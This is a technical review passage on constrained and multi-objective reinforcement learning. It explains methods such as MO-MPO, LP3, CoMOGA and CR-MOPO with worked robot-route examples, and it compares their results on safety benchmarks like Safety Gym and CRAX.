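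$$\max_\pi \big(J_{R_1}(\pi), \dots, J_{R_N}(\pi)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \ \text{ for } k = 1, \dots, M$$

When the objectives conflict, no single policy maximizes every return. The solution is therefore the set of feasible policies that no other feasible policy dominates. By contrast, a CMDP has only one reward, so the goal is to find a single policy.

The table adds battery use to three of the robot's routes, along with a new path over a hill.

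| Route | Trip time | Battery used | Seconds on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the lawn | 40 s | 20 | 30 |
| Path, cutting one bend | 55 s | 25 | 10 |
| Path all the way | 70 s | 30 | 0 |
| Hill path | 60 s | 45 | 0 |

On time and battery alone, driving across the lawn dominates the other three routes. If grass is banned entirely, only the ordinary path and the hill path remain, and neither dominates the other, so both belong to the solution. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) point out that deleting the unsafe policies from the ordinary front does not, in general, give the safe front. Here, the lawn route is the only one on the ordinary front, so deleting it would leave nothing.

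A CMDP's single answer is usually enough when there is one reward and the designer is sure of the limit. A set of policies is more useful when there are several task rewards or the limit is uncertain. *Set of Policies*, a page on Huang and colleagues' project website, explains that designers often have no exact limit in mind and want to see all the good policies within a range of costs. Suppose the groundskeeper knows only that more than 12 seconds on the grass would be too much. With return measured in the original delivery points, the feasible front runs from the path (cost 0, return 30) through the cut bend (10, 45) to the mixture that uses the whole allowance (12, 46.5). A CMDP with a limit of 12 returns only the last point. Huang and colleagues also treat costs as objectives, so their solution includes the lower-cost policies, and the groundskeeper can compare them before deciding.

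### Learning the preferences as well as the policy

Huang and colleagues call their framework Learning Preferences and Policies in Parallel, or LP3. It has two modules, which run side by side:

1. One module trains a policy for given preferences, which are numbers that set how much influence each reward and cost has.
2. The other module adjusts the preferences until the resulting policies meet the limits.

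The designer can choose the algorithm for each module separately. In Lagrangian training, the first module uses the preferences as weights in a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on the reward and $\lambda_k$ on each cost, and the second module adjusts them with the usual multiplier update.

Huang and colleagues replace the weighted sum of objectives with an algorithm called MO-MPO. They also have a version that learns a distribution of preferences instead of a single setting, so one training run produces a set of feasible policies.

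### An allowance for each objective

Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, designed MO-MPO because objectives often come in different units. A vacuuming robot might earn reward per square foot cleaned and pay penalties per kilowatt-hour of power and per newton-metre of motor effort. To choose weights for these, a designer has to know how large each number tends to be. MO-MPO instead gives each objective an allowance, which caps how far that objective may change the policy in one update. It measures change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

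$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a q(a)\,\ln\frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. Each update has three steps:

1. For every objective $k$, estimate $Q_k(s,a)$, the expected return on that objective if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
2. For every objective, find the policy $q_k$ that raises $Q_k$ as much as possible while its average divergence from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ stays within the allowance $\epsilon_k$. The solution has the form

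$$q_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{\eta_k}\right)$$

   where the allowance determines the "temperature" $\eta_k$. A larger allowance gives a lower temperature and a bigger change.

3. Fit one new policy to all the $q_k$ together by minimising the sum of $\mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,\pi)$, with a further cap on the overall change.

The estimates in step 1 have to assume the current policy. If the estimate for speed assumed that the robot would always take the fastest action from then on, it would be too optimistic, because the shared policy also has to serve the other objectives.

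The two-action problem, in which the risky action brings more reward and more cost, shows how this differs from a weighted sum. Suppose the allowance is 0.028 for the reward and 0.037 for the cost, and the agent starts by taking the risk half of the time. The policy improved for reward takes it 62% of the time, and the one improved for cost takes it 37% of the time. If the agent can use any probability, the best fit to both is their average, about 49%. Further updates lower the probability until it reaches 20%. At that point the two improved policies take the risk 30% and 10% of the time, which averages to 20%, so the policy stops changing.

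That is the best feasible policy under a limit of 0.2. No fixed weights can single it out, because a weighted sum always pushes the probability in the same direction or not at all. Two fixed allowances can keep the policy there, because under MO-MPO the strength of each push depends on the current policy. Going from 20% to 10% is a larger change in KL divergence than going from 20% to 30%, so the cost needs the larger allowance to balance the reward.

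If the designer multiplies every reward by 100, the temperature for the reward at this point rises from about 1.1 to 111 and the improved policy stays exactly the same, so the scale of the reward does not matter. The allowances, however, strongly affect the policy. With allowances of 0.020 for the reward and 0.082 for the cost, the agent would settle at a risk of about 5%. LP3's second module finds suitable allowances by measuring the costs, much as Lagrangian training finds multipliers. The limit on a cost must still be set in that cost's own units.

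Abdolmaleki and colleagues have doubts about limits, because designers often cannot tell in advance how much motor effort a task will need. They also point out a difficulty with continuous actions, such as steering angles. Most policies for these output a single action or a bell-shaped distribution around one. If one objective favours steering left around a tree and another favours steering right, the bell-shaped distribution that best fits both is centred on the tree.

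MO-MPO found all the Pareto-optimal policies in a popular benchmark for multi-objective learning. It also outperformed weighted sums on complex control tasks, some with more than 20 action dimensions, in tests that included a real robot.

### How LP3 performed

According to the *solution quality* page on the project's website, LP3 with MO-MPO outperformed existing approaches on seven of nine continuous control tasks from three collections. The main baseline was LP3 with a weighted sum, which is Lagrangian training. Both are versions of LP3, so the comparison mainly tests how the objectives are combined.

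Huang and colleagues also tested the version that learns a set of policies. On a simulated humanoid that had to walk with a limit on its joint angles, this version exceeded the limit by less than any baseline did. On a four-legged robot with the same kind of limit, the method found a shuffling gait that stayed within the limit, while no baseline found a policy that complied.

The advantage depends on how strict the limit is. The project's website describes a version of the walking task that limits the size of the motor commands. At an easy limit of 2 per step, or 2,000 per episode, the two methods found similarly good policies, as expected, since how a method balances two objectives matters less when they hardly conflict.

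Huang and colleagues also used a toy problem with a concave front. A Lagrangian method cannot settle on a point in the concave part, because no weighting of the objectives makes such a point optimal. MO-MPO can in principle settle there, because each objective's influence on the policy depends on its allowance and not on how steeply its return rises.

One network learned a set of policies for a humanoid that had to run with a cost of less than 3 per step. After training, a user moves along the Pareto front by giving the network another preference from the learned distribution. This was repeated in three training runs, and a walking humanoid was also trained with four objectives, two of which had limits.

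Rival researchers have criticised LP3 on theoretical grounds. Gu, Sel and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe and Balanced* that it relies heavily on its estimates of future returns and has no proof that training converges or that violations stay small. Kim and colleagues regard its adjustment of preferences as a form of the Lagrangian method, with the same weakness: the policy and the preferences change at the same time, so an error in one can disrupt the other.

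### Updates that help every objective

Kim and colleagues' own method addresses a different problem. Neural networks learn in small steps, and a step that improves the weighted sum of the objectives may make one of them worse. This gradient conflict, as they call it, can leave training stuck at a poor policy because the objective with the steepest gradient dominates the early steps.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradient is $(4, 0)$ for speed and $(-1, 1)$ for battery saving. A step of length 1 along their equally weighted average raises speed by about 3.8 units and lowers battery saving by about 0.6 units.

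CoMOGA, short for "constrained multi-objective gradient aggregator", rules out such a step by turning the objectives into constraints. If $g_i$ is the gradient of objective $i$, $\omega_i$ its preference and $\epsilon$ the largest step allowed, the method looks for the shortest step $\Delta$ that satisfies

$$g_i^\top \Delta \ \ge\ \omega_i\,\epsilon\,\lVert g_i\rVert \ \text{ for every objective}, \qquad J_{C_k} + b_k^\top \Delta \ \le\ d_k \ \text{ for every cost}$$

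where $b_k$ is the gradient of cost $k$. It then shortens the step if it is longer than $\epsilon$. The right-hand side of the first condition is the share $\omega_i$ of what objective $i$ could gain if it had the step to itself. In the example, with equal preferences and no limits, the step is about $(0.38, 0.92)$. It gains 1.5 units of speed and 0.5 units of battery saving. Rescaling an objective changes both sides of its condition equally, so the units drop out here too.

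If the current policy already breaks a limit, CoMOGA ignores the objectives and takes the shortest step that brings the costs back within their limits. It needs no multipliers that persist from one update to the next. Kim and colleagues prove that a slightly modified version converges to a policy on the feasible front if there are finitely many states and actions and some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit. To cover the whole front, they train one network that takes the preferences as input.

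Kim and colleagues tested their method on six tasks with limits. In two of them, a four-legged or two-legged robot had to follow speed commands and save energy, with limits on its balance, the height of its centre of mass and the timing of its footsteps. In the other four, one or two simple robots had to reach goals without entering hazardous areas. They compared their method with LP3 and with three multi-objective or multi-task methods (PD-MORL, CAPQL and CAGrad), to which they added Lagrangian multipliers.

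CoMOGA and CAPQL met all the limits in all six tasks, but CAPQL did poorly in the tasks with a single robot. LP3 and PD-MORL each broke a limit in at least one task. These results are averages over five runs, so individual runs may still have exceeded a limit.

CoMOGA also had the largest hypervolume in every task, although CAGrad came close in one. Hypervolume is the area or volume between a front and a fixed reference point. It grows when the policies get better or cover a wider range of trade-offs. Kim and colleagues excluded policies that broke limits, which lowered the hypervolume of methods that produced them. LP3 was about as good as CoMOGA on the four-legged robot and clearly worse on the two-legged one, which falls over more easily.

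Two further experiments each replaced one part of CoMOGA. It kept to the limits less steadily when multipliers replaced its own way of handling them. When a weighted sum replaced its conditions on the objectives, it still met the limits, but its hypervolume fell. Both parts therefore seem to contribute to its performance, at least for walking robots.

The rule that no objective may get worse also has a drawback, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Moving along the front means giving up some of one objective for another, and CoMOGA is not designed to do this. Once a policy reaches a point on the front, it tends to stay at that point, so the trained set may cover only a narrow part of the front.

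### Switching between objectives and limits

Gu and colleagues relax the rule slightly. Their method, CR-MOPO, looks for the step close to the average gradient that gives the worst-off objective the largest weighted gain. Before every update, it checks whether all the costs are within their limits, allowing a small tolerance. If they are, it improves the objectives. Otherwise, it picks any cost that is too high and takes a step to reduce only that cost.

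In problems with finitely many states, they prove that the excess over each limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ updates. The proof covers a policy picked at random from those that passed the check during training. Like other guarantees for mixtures, it doesn't cover the final policy.

Gu and colleagues built a set of simulated robot tasks, each with several objectives and a limit on the average cost per step. The limits ranged from 0.03 for a two-legged walker to 0.9 for a humanoid. They report that CR-MOPO stayed within the limits while rewards rose. However, in most tasks the method began to reduce violations only after the first 40 rounds of training, so the results provide little evidence about safety early in training.

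They also compared CR-MOPO with LP3 on two tasks, with a cost limit of 1.5 in both. The table gives approximate rewards after training.

| Robot and objective | LP3 | CR-MOPO |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, moving | 250 | Over 600 |
| Walker, keeping its height | 800 | Over 800 |
| Humanoid, moving left | 400 | 600 |
| Humanoid, moving forward | 300 | At least 400 |

CR-MOPO did at least as well on every objective. Gu and colleagues attribute this to how their method optimizes only the rewards while the costs are safely within the limits. This also lets policies drift close to a limit, so the researchers suggest setting a stricter one.

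Another remedy is to limit the cost and also make reducing it an objective. In a test with a running robot and a strict cost limit of 0.005, this method earned more reward and kept to the limit better than using the limit alone. Gu and colleagues compare it to running along the middle of a road instead of the edge, where every misstep forces a correction. The added objective resembles the small extra penalty that kept the delivery robot from using up its whole allowance.

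### Using limits to map the front

Limits can also help to explore a front when there are no safety rules at all. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, present a method called C-MORL, which first trains a few policies with different fixed weights. These leave gaps on the front. The method picks the policies with the most distant neighbours and extends each of them in several directions. To extend a policy $\pi_r$ towards objective $l$, it solves

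$$\max_\pi\ J_{R_l}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{R_i}(\pi) \ge \beta\, J_{R_i}(\pi_r) \ \text{ for every } i \ne l$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, which worked best in tests on a simulated ant, each step may reduce each of the other returns by at most 10% to raise the chosen one. These losses can add up to about 65% of an objective's original value after ten steps, because each minimum is reset relative to the current policy's return. This helps exploration because it lets the method move along the Pareto front, which CoMOGA cannot do. However, the minimums don't protect an objective that matters for safety, which would need a fixed limit.

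An older approach, the epsilon-constraint method, divides the range of each constrained objective into levels and solves a separate problem for each combination of levels. With nine objectives, eight of them constrained at ten levels each, this would mean solving 100 million problems. The computation in C-MORL grows only linearly with the number of objectives.

Liu and colleagues tested C-MORL on ten tasks, including simulated robots and the heating of buildings, against up to five other methods per task. It had the largest hypervolume in all ten. On a heating task with nine objectives, its hypervolume was about 9% larger than that of the next-best method, and three of the five other methods did not finish within 100 hours. The tasks had no safety limits, so there are no violation figures.

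### Preferences that change during an episode

A user with a set of feasible policies may be tempted to switch between them, for instance to favour speed in open space and caution near obstacles. Switching can break a limit that every policy in the set obeys. Suppose one policy drives fast but only in an empty lane, and another drives slowly among pedestrians. Both may be safe, but if a robot follows the slow policy into the crowd and then changes to the fast one, it is in a situation that did not occur in the fast policy's training.

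In the workshop paper *Learning Feasible Scalarizations in Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using a Stochastic Meta-Policy*, Al Ozaibi, Toquebiau and colleagues (2026) train a policy to switch between objective weights under a limit. Every five steps, this policy chooses new weights for reaching goals, making progress, saving energy and avoiding collisions, and passes them to a second policy that controls movement. The limit applies to the combined behaviour of both policies, so training penalises a switch that leads to collisions.

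The test environment was a corridor with a goal at one end or the other and slowly moving obstacles in the middle. The limit was two collisions per episode of 1,000 steps. During the first two stages of training, which had no limit, collisions often spiked far above two. Once training enforced the limit, the average settled below it, and the task reward fell but did not collapse. The agent gave more weight to avoiding collisions when it was near the obstacles and less after passing them. This evidence is preliminary because it comes from one task and three runs, with no comparison to another method. Al Ozaibi and colleagues also acknowledge that their weight-choosing policy may partly be correcting a poor controller rather than choosing among good trade-offs.

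### Strict order and concave utilities

Besides setting limits, the designer can rank the objectives in a strict order of importance, called a lexicographic order. The agent compares policies on the top objective and uses the next one only to break ties. Another option is a concave utility, a formula in which each further unit of harm counts for more than the one before, so that large shortfalls matter most.

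The three methods can give different results even in a small problem. Suppose the delivery robot must use the same route on every trip and the groundskeeper cares about both the lawn and the flower beds.

| Route | Delivery points | Seconds on the lawn | Seconds in flower beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Garden edge | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Through the beds | 30 | 0 | 12 |

With limits of 6 seconds on each surface, the robot takes the short cut. If the order is lawn, then flower beds, then points, it drives through the beds. For a concave utility, let $x$ and $y$ be the seconds on the two surfaces:

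$$U = \text{points} - e^{x/2} - e^{y/2}$$

The short cut scores 19.8, the garden edge 46.7 and the route through the beds −374, so the robot follows the garden edge.

*Limits* work best when a standard already exists, such as a legal noise level, and some policy can meet it. They give a poor result here if the groundskeeper would gladly give up 10 delivery points to spare the garden 10 seconds of driving, because a limit doesn't reward doing better than required. Limits also don't show which policy to choose when every policy breaks at least one of them. If roadworks closed the first two routes and opened a new one with 7 seconds on each surface, neither remaining route would be feasible, even though the new one only narrowly fails.

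*Strict order* works best when many policies tie on the top objective. If several routes avoid the lawn, the robot can choose the one that also does best on the next objective, without weights or limits. But exact ties are rare for quantities such as energy use or the risk of a crash, so the lower objectives may have no influence. In the table, the robot avoids 1 second on the lawn by spending 11 more seconds in the flower beds. In the extreme case, a self-driving car never leaves the garage because that minimizes the risk of a crash.

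Abdolmaleki and colleagues mention two ways earlier researchers relaxed the order. One is to set a threshold for an objective, so that it counts only until it reaches a satisfactory level. With thresholds of 6 seconds, the short cut and the garden edge tie on both surfaces, and the robot takes the short cut, as it does under limits. Unlike limits, the order still ranks the routes when none of them meets the thresholds. The other way is to allow some slack, so that the agent may accept a slightly worse result on a higher-priority objective to improve a lower-priority one.

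*A concave utility* works best when several harms all get worse quickly and there is no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable. It still ranks the routes sensibly after the roadworks, since the route with 7 seconds on each surface scores −6 and the route through the beds scores −374. It also spreads harm across the objectives instead of concentrating it on one.

However, the formula has many of the same problems as fixed weights. Replacing the 2 in both exponents with a 4 makes the short cut the best route, with a score of 51.0 against 47.4 for the garden edge, and the right number is no easier to choose than a penalty weight. The formula also doesn't rule out any route. If the route through the beds earned 500 points, it would have the highest score, 96, despite its 12 seconds in the flower beds.

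The designer also has to decide whether to apply the formula to each step or to the total for an episode. Ten seconds on the lawn lower the utility by 147 if the formula is applied to the total, but by only 6.5 if it is applied to each second separately, because the penalty for a single second is small.

Li and colleagues combine limits with a utility of this kind. The limits decide which policies are allowed, and the following formula chooses among them:

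$$\mu \log \sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda_i\,\big(V_i^* + \iota - J_{R_i}(\pi)\big)}{\mu}\right)$$

Here $V_i^*$ is the best return on objective $i$ that any safe policy can achieve, $\lambda_i$ is now a preference weight rather than a multiplier, and $\iota$ is a small constant. Training minimizes the formula's value, which is nearly equal to the largest weighted shortfall when the smoothing parameter $\mu$ is close to zero.

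Under the ban on grass, the ordinary path takes 10 seconds longer than the best safe time, and the hill path uses 15 units more battery than necessary. If the designer treats a second and a unit of battery as equally important and $\mu$ is very small, the robot does best by taking the hill path on 40% of trips, for an average shortfall of 6 seconds and 6 units of battery. No weighted sum has this mixture as its only optimum. Li and colleagues prove that their formula can reach every point on the safe front, and that all the best policies for a given set of positive weights have the same returns. The proof relies on randomised policies.

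Their learning algorithm also keeps to the limits during training. It uses the highest estimates of reward and cost that are plausible given the data so far. The high reward estimates encourage the agent to explore, and the high cost estimates keep it cautious. With high probability, every policy it tries has an expected cost within the limits, though single episodes may go over. The gap to the best safe policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes.

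This guarantee applies to problems with finitely many states, and the designer must already have a policy that meets every limit with room to spare and know how large that margin is. For a self-driving car, Li and colleagues suggest a conservative controller with strict speed limits. A designer without such a policy can use a version of the method that first searches for one. This version breaks the limits during training, but the total violation doesn't grow with the length of training.

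## Evidence from simulated control and robots

Most guarantees for constrained training cover only problems with finitely many states. They don't cover the neural networks that control robots, so researchers have to train agents, mainly in simulators, and count how often they exceed their limits. Agents trained with multipliers usually end training close to their limits on average, though they can lose much of their reward in the process. There is far less evidence that limits met in simulation also hold on real machines.

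### Safety Gym

OpenAI's release page for *Safety Gym* (November 2019) introduced simulated tasks for measuring progress towards agents that respect safety limits while they train. Ray and colleagues built the tasks around three robots: a point that moves on a plane, a car with two driven wheels and a four-legged walker. Each robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Danger zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects stand in the way, and their layout changes at the start of every episode. The three robots, three objectives and two levels of clutter combine to make 18 tasks.

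Each step with an unsafe contact counts as 1, and the limit is an average of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, so the robot may be in breach 2.5% of the time. Ray and colleagues tested PPO and an older related algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), each with and without multipliers, as well as constrained policy optimisation (CPO). The table gives averages over all 18 tasks as percentages of the figures for PPO without a limit.

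| Method | Return | Excess over the limit | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| TRPO, no limit | 109.4 | 113.2 | 100.4 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 24.0 | 2.6 | 24.5 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 33.1 | 1.8 | 26.5 |
| CPO | 78.4 | 59.3 | 64.6 |

The excess column counts only cost above the limit, so a run well below the limit can't offset one above it. If PPO without a limit had a cost of 100, it would be 75 over the limit, and 2.6% of that excess is about 2. The agents with multipliers came close to complying, but they lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of the return.

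CPO kept most of the return but removed only about 40% of the excess. This contradicted the paper that introduced CPO, which had found that it enforced limits better than Lagrangian training. Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers, so bias against CPO is unlikely to explain the difference. Ray and colleagues blame errors in CPO's approximations, which they think matter more on these harder tasks.

The averages hide large differences between robots. TRPO with a multiplier earned 56.5% of PPO's unconstrained return on the point robot, 37.4% on the car and 5.4% on the walker. PPO with a multiplier earned nothing on the walker. The walker did learn to move when trained without a limit, so the difficulty was learning to walk while the multiplier penalized contacts. CPO exceeded the limit on the walker by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did.

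Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks its limit below every agent that meets it. This is reasonable for a safety test, but it ranks a walker that stands still above one that crosses the room and hits a vase too often. A compliance figure therefore means little without the return. Ray and colleagues ran each method only three times per task, with hand-tuned settings, and warn that the results do not show the best each method can do.

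### The successors

According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), Ji and colleagues took over and extended OpenAI's tasks in 2023 as Safety-Gymnasium, and also wrote the SafePO library of training methods. Safety-Gymnasium includes the running robots with speed limits that Spoor and colleagues used in their study of multipliers.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) rebuilt tasks of this kind to run entirely on a graphics processor. On three shared tasks, their simulator's peak speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium. Their full comparison took two weeks, and they estimate that it would have taken close to a year on the older software. The comparison covers eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten training runs of 500 million steps for each method and a limit of 25 throughout. The table summarises the 24 combinations of task and level, averaging the ten runs for each.

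| Method | How it treats the cost | Combinations below the limit | Highest average cost | Best reward among compliant methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 1,244.7 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it with a fixed weight of 1 | 12 | 418.0 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Ordinary multiplier | 23 | 25.3 | 2 |
| PPOPID | Multiplier with PID control | 19 | 26.5 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 6 | 480.5 | 1 |
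| P3O | Raises a penalty while the limit is exceeded | 17 | 29.0 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Limits the size and cost of each update | 20 | 32.5 | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 36.3 | 3 |

Counting passes and failures exaggerates some of the differences between methods. PPOPID failed five times, but never by more than 1.5. The fixed penalty failed twelve times, once with nearly 17 times the permitted cost. The ordinary multiplier was the most reliable method by this measure, but it seldom had the best reward.

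How much reward the agent lost by complying varied with the difficulty of the task. In the easiest version of a task where a point robot collects goals, PPO earned a reward of 36.6 with a constraint cost of 100.4. The ordinary Lagrange multiplier method earned 34.3 with a cost of 24.9, so it removed three-quarters of the cost while losing only 6% of the reward. In the hardest version, the multiplier method earned 7.0, while P3O also complied and earned 56.0.

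PPO earned a reward of only 25.7 in that hardest version, less than half as much as P3O, although it had no limit. A limit can only shrink the set of permitted policies, so the best unconstrained policy must earn at least as much as the best constrained one. PPO had evidently failed to find a good policy, so its reward is a poor baseline for measuring how much reward is lost by enforcing the safety limit on this task.

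Some methods also met a limit while earning almost no reward. In the hardest version of another task, a six-legged robot must move forward with four of its feet off the ground. All the methods that met this limit earned a reward between 0.0 and 0.1. P3O's reward of 0.1 here is one of its eight best results.

Tomilin and colleagues also trained agents using the ordinary multiplier with cost limits of 15 and 35. The cost followed the limit on every task. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it, as happens on a Pareto front that curves outwards.

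To check its simulator, *CRAX* trained a four-legged "ant" under a speed limit in both that simulator and Safety-Gymnasium, using OmniSafe's multiplier method for the Safety-Gymnasium version. Over ten runs in each, both versions reached a return of about 3,000, and the cost oscillated around 25 instead of settling below it. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly reports that most of the methods it tested oscillated near the limit and had trouble finding a consistently safe policy. That paper proposes a rival method, so its comparison may be biased, but the *CRAX* training curves show the same oscillation.

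### Bad runs, easy limits and weak baselines

An average just below the limit usually means that some runs are above it. The ordinary multiplier had an average cost of 24.9 on three of the 24 combinations. If one of the ten runs had a cost of 23, the other nine would average 25.1, which is above the limit. A designer will deploy one trained agent, so the share of runs that comply would be more useful than the average.

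Results from a small number of runs are also unreliable. Tomilin and colleagues repeated the easiest level of every task 20 times and calculated the 95% confidence interval for the mean after each additional run. The interval extended about 90% either side of the mean with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to agree. Many comparisons in this field, including the original one from Ray and colleagues, use three runs.

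Final costs don't show how much a method broke its limits during training. On a humanoid with a speed limit, P3O met the limit at the end of training, but its average excess during training was larger than the entire allowance. On every task where either PPOPID or the ordinary multiplier broke a limit during training, PPOPID broke it less. Their final results look similar, but the difference would matter a good deal when training on a physical robot.

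Cost limits are often easy to meet and are seldom based on a judgement about acceptable harm. On the easiest level of two of the eight tasks, PPO stayed below the limit of 25 without optimising for it, so meeting the limit there is not evidence that a constrained method works. The same limit applies to episodes of 200 steps and of 2,000 steps, which suggests that it is a convention inherited from Safety Gym. *SB-TRPO* instead sets the limit to zero and reports each agent's probability of staying safe. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Safety-Gymnasium is designed for limits on expected total cost, and had to convert the budget into a per-step threshold to test a stricter kind of safety.

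*CRAX* used a fixed penalty weight of 1 on every task. This was clearly too high for the humanoid at the easiest level, where the agent incurred a cost of only 1.0 against a limit of 25, and far too low for a robot pushing a block, where the cost reached 150.8. The comparison therefore can't show that a multiplier would beat a well-chosen weight. Spoor and colleagues' search over fixed weights is a fairer test, and the multiplier's advantage was less consistent there. The *CRAX* results do support the claim that multipliers are more convenient, because the multiplier methods also used one group of settings for all tasks and ended near or below the limit in almost every case.

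Settings that have nothing to do with safety can reverse the ranking of methods. PPO has a "clip" parameter that restricts how far each update may change the policy. On the block-pushing task, the ordinary multiplier earned a reward of 25.3 with this parameter at 0.3, about half of FOCOPS's 50.3. Lowering it to 0.1 raised the multiplier's reward to 81.2, with a cost of 24.9. Sauté may have done poorly for a similar reason, since its penalty for exceeding the budget was only 1 per step. Raising the penalty to 20 in the goal-collecting task cut the cost from 93.6 to 12.2, but the reward fell from 34.6 to −11.2, so a good value may be hard to find.

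### Several limits in one task

Most of these benchmarks add up all types of violation and set one limit on the total. In *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) treated each rule as a separate constraint. Their simulated robots had to circle a point or reach goals under two rules, one against leaving the permitted area or colliding and one against excessive speed. A harder version added a minimum speed.

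Yao and colleagues call two rules redundant if the gradients of their costs point in nearly the same direction, and conflicting if they point in nearly opposite directions. When a speeding car drifts out of its lane, staying in the lane and avoiding a collision may both require the same correction. Each rule has its own multiplier, so both multipliers rise and together push the car towards caution twice as hard as either would alone. A minimum-speed rule pushes the other way, and the agent can get stuck between caution and speed.

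Their method, gradient shaping, changes how each update uses the rules:

1. Put the rules in random order and keep the first.
2. Go through the others, and keep each one only if its gradient is neither too similar nor too opposed to any gradient already kept.
3. Pick one of the kept rules at random and use its gradient, scaled by the share of rules kept.

Like CoMOGA, it works on the gradients directly, but it still uses multipliers to weight the rules. The table compares it with three other ways of combining the rules, all using TRPO. Each cell gives the average reward and, in brackets, the highest ratio of cost to limit among the rules. A ratio of 1 or less means that every rule was met.

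| Task | All rules together | One rule at random | Most-broken rule only | Gradient shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, two rules | 284 (1.01) | 362 (4.51) | 331 (1.24) | 330 (1.20) |
| Car, two rules | 218 (1.03) | 266 (2.14) | 240 (1.01) | 243 (1.01) |
| Ball, three rules | 262 (1.09) | 654 (3.66) | 14 (1.32) | 310 (0.93) |
| Car, three rules | 34 (1.18) | 220 (1.99) | 37 (1.01) | 176 (0.65) |

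The usual approach of applying all the multipliers together works tolerably with two rules, but with three the car earns almost no reward and still breaks a limit. Roy and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when their agent obeyed five rules but never reached its goal. Gradient shaping recovers much of the reward while keeping both robots within all three limits on average.

Gradient shaping did not reliably keep costs within the limits. Yao and colleagues repeated these four tasks with three other learning algorithms, for 16 comparisons in all, with five runs per setting. Gradient shaping exceeded a limit on average in nine comparisons, by up to 40%, while applying all the rules together did so in 13. In one of those 13, the average cost was 5.57 times the limit with a standard deviation of 12.24, so a few very bad results probably account for most of that average. The convergence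 proof for gradient shaping also leaves an error that grows with the number of rules the method discards and does not disappear with longer training.

### Lane changes on the highway

Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, made an early direct comparison of constraints, reward shaping and what they call Lagrangian training. Their agent decides when to change lanes on a simulated highway. Its reward is higher the closer it stays to a desired speed. It must change lanes only when safe, keep right if there is a gap of at least ten seconds, and make no more than two lane changes in ten seconds.

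Q-learning estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action, the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. Kalweit and colleagues restrict "as well as possible" to the set $S(s')$ of actions that the rules permit in the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a' \in S(s')} Q(s',a')\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left branch leads to a reward of 3 through a forbidden state, or to a reward of 1 without entering it. The right branch leads to a reward of 2. Ordinary Q-learning values the left branch at 3. A filter added after training would let the agent turn left, block the forbidden step and leave it with 1. The restricted update values the left branch at 1 from the start, so the agent turns right and earns 2. This repairs a weakness of safety filters, which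 correct an agent that has learned its values without them.

On small problems of this type, the restricted update needed 25% fewer samples than a penalty of minus infinity when there was one tempting forbidden branch, and up to 90% fewer when there were ten.

In the highway task, Kalweit and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of weights for reward shaping and 50 for their "Lagrangian" method. The resulting agents either drove fast and broke many rules or drove slowly and broke few. Over ten training runs, only constrained Q-learning kept every rule at every step, and its agents drove close to the desired speed. An agent with a filter added after training never changed lanes.

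The comparison is uneven. The shaped reward penalised every lane change and every second spent away from the right-hand lane, including during legal overtaking, so no choice of weights could have made it match the actual rules. The "Lagrangian" method added penalties with fixed weights to the network's training loss, so it had no multiplier that responded to breaches. Constrained Q-learning excludes actions that break the safety and keep-right rules before the agent chooses, so it complies perfectly with those two rules by design, as long as the rule checker is correct. Only compliance with the limit on lane changes depended on what the network learned.

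They also trained an agent on 147 hours of real traffic filmed from above German highways, from which they extracted about 5,000 lane changes. They tested this agent only in the simulator, not in a car on the road. It matched the simulator-trained agent when there were 20 to 40 vehicles on the road, and differed from it more in heavier traffic. The experiment shows that the method can learn from human driving data.

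### Legged robots

One practical reason to use constraints in robotics is that reward weights are slow to tune. A walking robot has to follow commands without overloading its motors, hitting its own legs or vibrating, and engineers usually add a reward term for each requirement. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh et al., 2023) says that there are usually ten or more terms and that tuning their weights often takes several months.

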